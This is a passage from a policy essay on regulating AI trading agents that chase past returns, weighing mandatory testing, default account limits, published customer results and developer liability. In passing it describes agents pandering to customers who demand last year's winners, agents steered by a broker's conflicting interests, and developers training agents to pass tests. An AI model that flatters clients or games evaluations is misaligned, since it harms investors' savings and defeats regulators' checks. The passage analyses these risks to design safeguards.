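Regulators could instead require developers or brokers to test agents for return chasing and publish the results. This is the only option that directly addresses mistaken beliefs. It could also address pandering if the test included a client who presses for last year's winner. It would do less about conflicts of interest, because a broker could pass the test and then give the agent a data feed of popular stocks.

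FINRA only suggests that firms test AI tools for privacy, integrity, reliability and accuracy, and keep track of which model version they used. An agent could do well on all of these tests and still chase returns. The UK's FCA lets firms test AI in live markets with its support, but participation is voluntary.

A regulator that required a test would have to decide who runs it. A developer can test its general assistant, but not every instruction that millions of customers might write. A broker can test the common models with its own tools and standard connection, which seems the more practical place to start. Since every new model would need a fresh test, a small broker might admit only two or three models, which would increase the risk that many customers' agents make the same mistake.

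Developers might also train agents to pass the tests. That matters less if testers keep drawing new fund histories, since an agent that ignores random past returns in every new test has learned roughly the right behavior. A more serious problem is that nobody knows what score should count as a failure, or how much customers lose at a given score. For now, publishing scores would be better than setting a pass mark, and it would fit Atkins's promise not to dictate which models firms use.

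### Default limits on agent accounts

A regulator could require brokers to open every agent account with certain limits switched on. The House letter asks the SEC about several safeguards, including limits on funding, positions and order sizes, and procedures for approving trades. For return chasing, a limit on turnover and a cap on holdings in each sector would be more useful than a cap on order size. These limits reduce the damage whether the agent is biased, pandering to the customer or serving its supplier. They also work for outside agents, since every order passes through the broker.

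A default protects customers only until they change it, as they can with Robinhood's trade approvals, and those most excited about last year's winners may be the quickest to do so. A week's delay before a looser limit takes effect would help, but some customers would move to a broker abroad or a crypto exchange to avoid the wait.

A broker may also see too little of a customer's savings to set sensible limits. If a customer has $99,000 in index funds elsewhere and gives an agent $1,000, the agent can put only 1% of her money at risk, even if it spends everything on one stock. A diversification rule would do very little for her, but it could help a great deal if the agent controlled her whole retirement fund. Limits should therefore apply only when an agent controls more than a certain sum, or a certain share of what the customer holds with the broker.

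### Publishing customers' results

Rules could also require agent suppliers to publish what their customers earned, not only what the agent earned. This would address customers who chase agents' returns. It would do little about an agent's own choices, though suppliers with poor results might improve those choices.

The customer who gave an agent $1,000, saw it gain 40% in the first year, added $9,000, and then lost 20% in the second ended up with $8,320. If she had made the same deposits in a balanced fund that gained 5% each year, she would have had $10,552.50. Yet the supplier could truthfully advertise that its agent had beaten the fund, because the agent's time-weighted return over the two years was 12% and the fund's was 10.25%.

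That last comparison is a better figure to publish than the money-weighted return alone. It avoids the hindsight effect because it counts only what each dollar earned after she deposited it. Brokers already have the dates and amounts, so the calculation would take them little work.

Publishing customers' results could encourage return chasing, though. When US retirement plans had to show fees and past returns side by side, savers responded to both. A league table of customers' results would still show past performance, which is mostly luck over a year or two. Suppliers could also close agents with bad records and launch new ones. The rule should require suppliers to include closed agents, report several years of results, and show the shortfall in dollars before any percentage gain.

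### Liability for developers

The last option is to let customers sue developers for losses. In principle, this would address every cause of return chasing, because a developer that had to pay for the losses would want to prevent them, whatever caused them.

Current law makes it difficult for customers to recover trading losses from an AI agent's developer. US courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, and developers' terms of service usually limit what customers can recover. Customers can take a broker to FINRA arbitration, but not an AI company that isn't a FINRA member. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, cover software, so a customer could have a claim if a defective program deleted her files. The rules don't cover purely financial losses, such as savings lost through trading.

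Making developers pay for all losses would be a mistake. Suppose a fund is equally likely to gain or lose 40%. A customer who invests $10,000 breaks even on average. If the developer must cover her losses, she gains $4,000 half the time and loses nothing otherwise, for an average profit of $2,000 at the developer's expense. Customers would ask for the riskiest trades available, and developers would stop offering agents.

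Liability for carelessness is easier to defend. A developer might have to pay if it skipped a reasonable test, ignored a bad result, or let an agent exceed the customer's limits. Compensation would cover only the difference between the customer's actual result and what her agreed allocation would have produced. If the technology fund lost $5,000 and the agreed allocation would have lost $1,000 over the same period, she could claim $4,000. A court would still have to separate the agent's error from her own instruction to buy what was rising, which is another reason to keep the records.

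Courts could not apply this standard until someone established what a reasonable test is. Regulators would therefore do better to start with record-keeping, published test scores and limits at the broker, and to decide on wider liability once they know how much money agents' return chasing costs.
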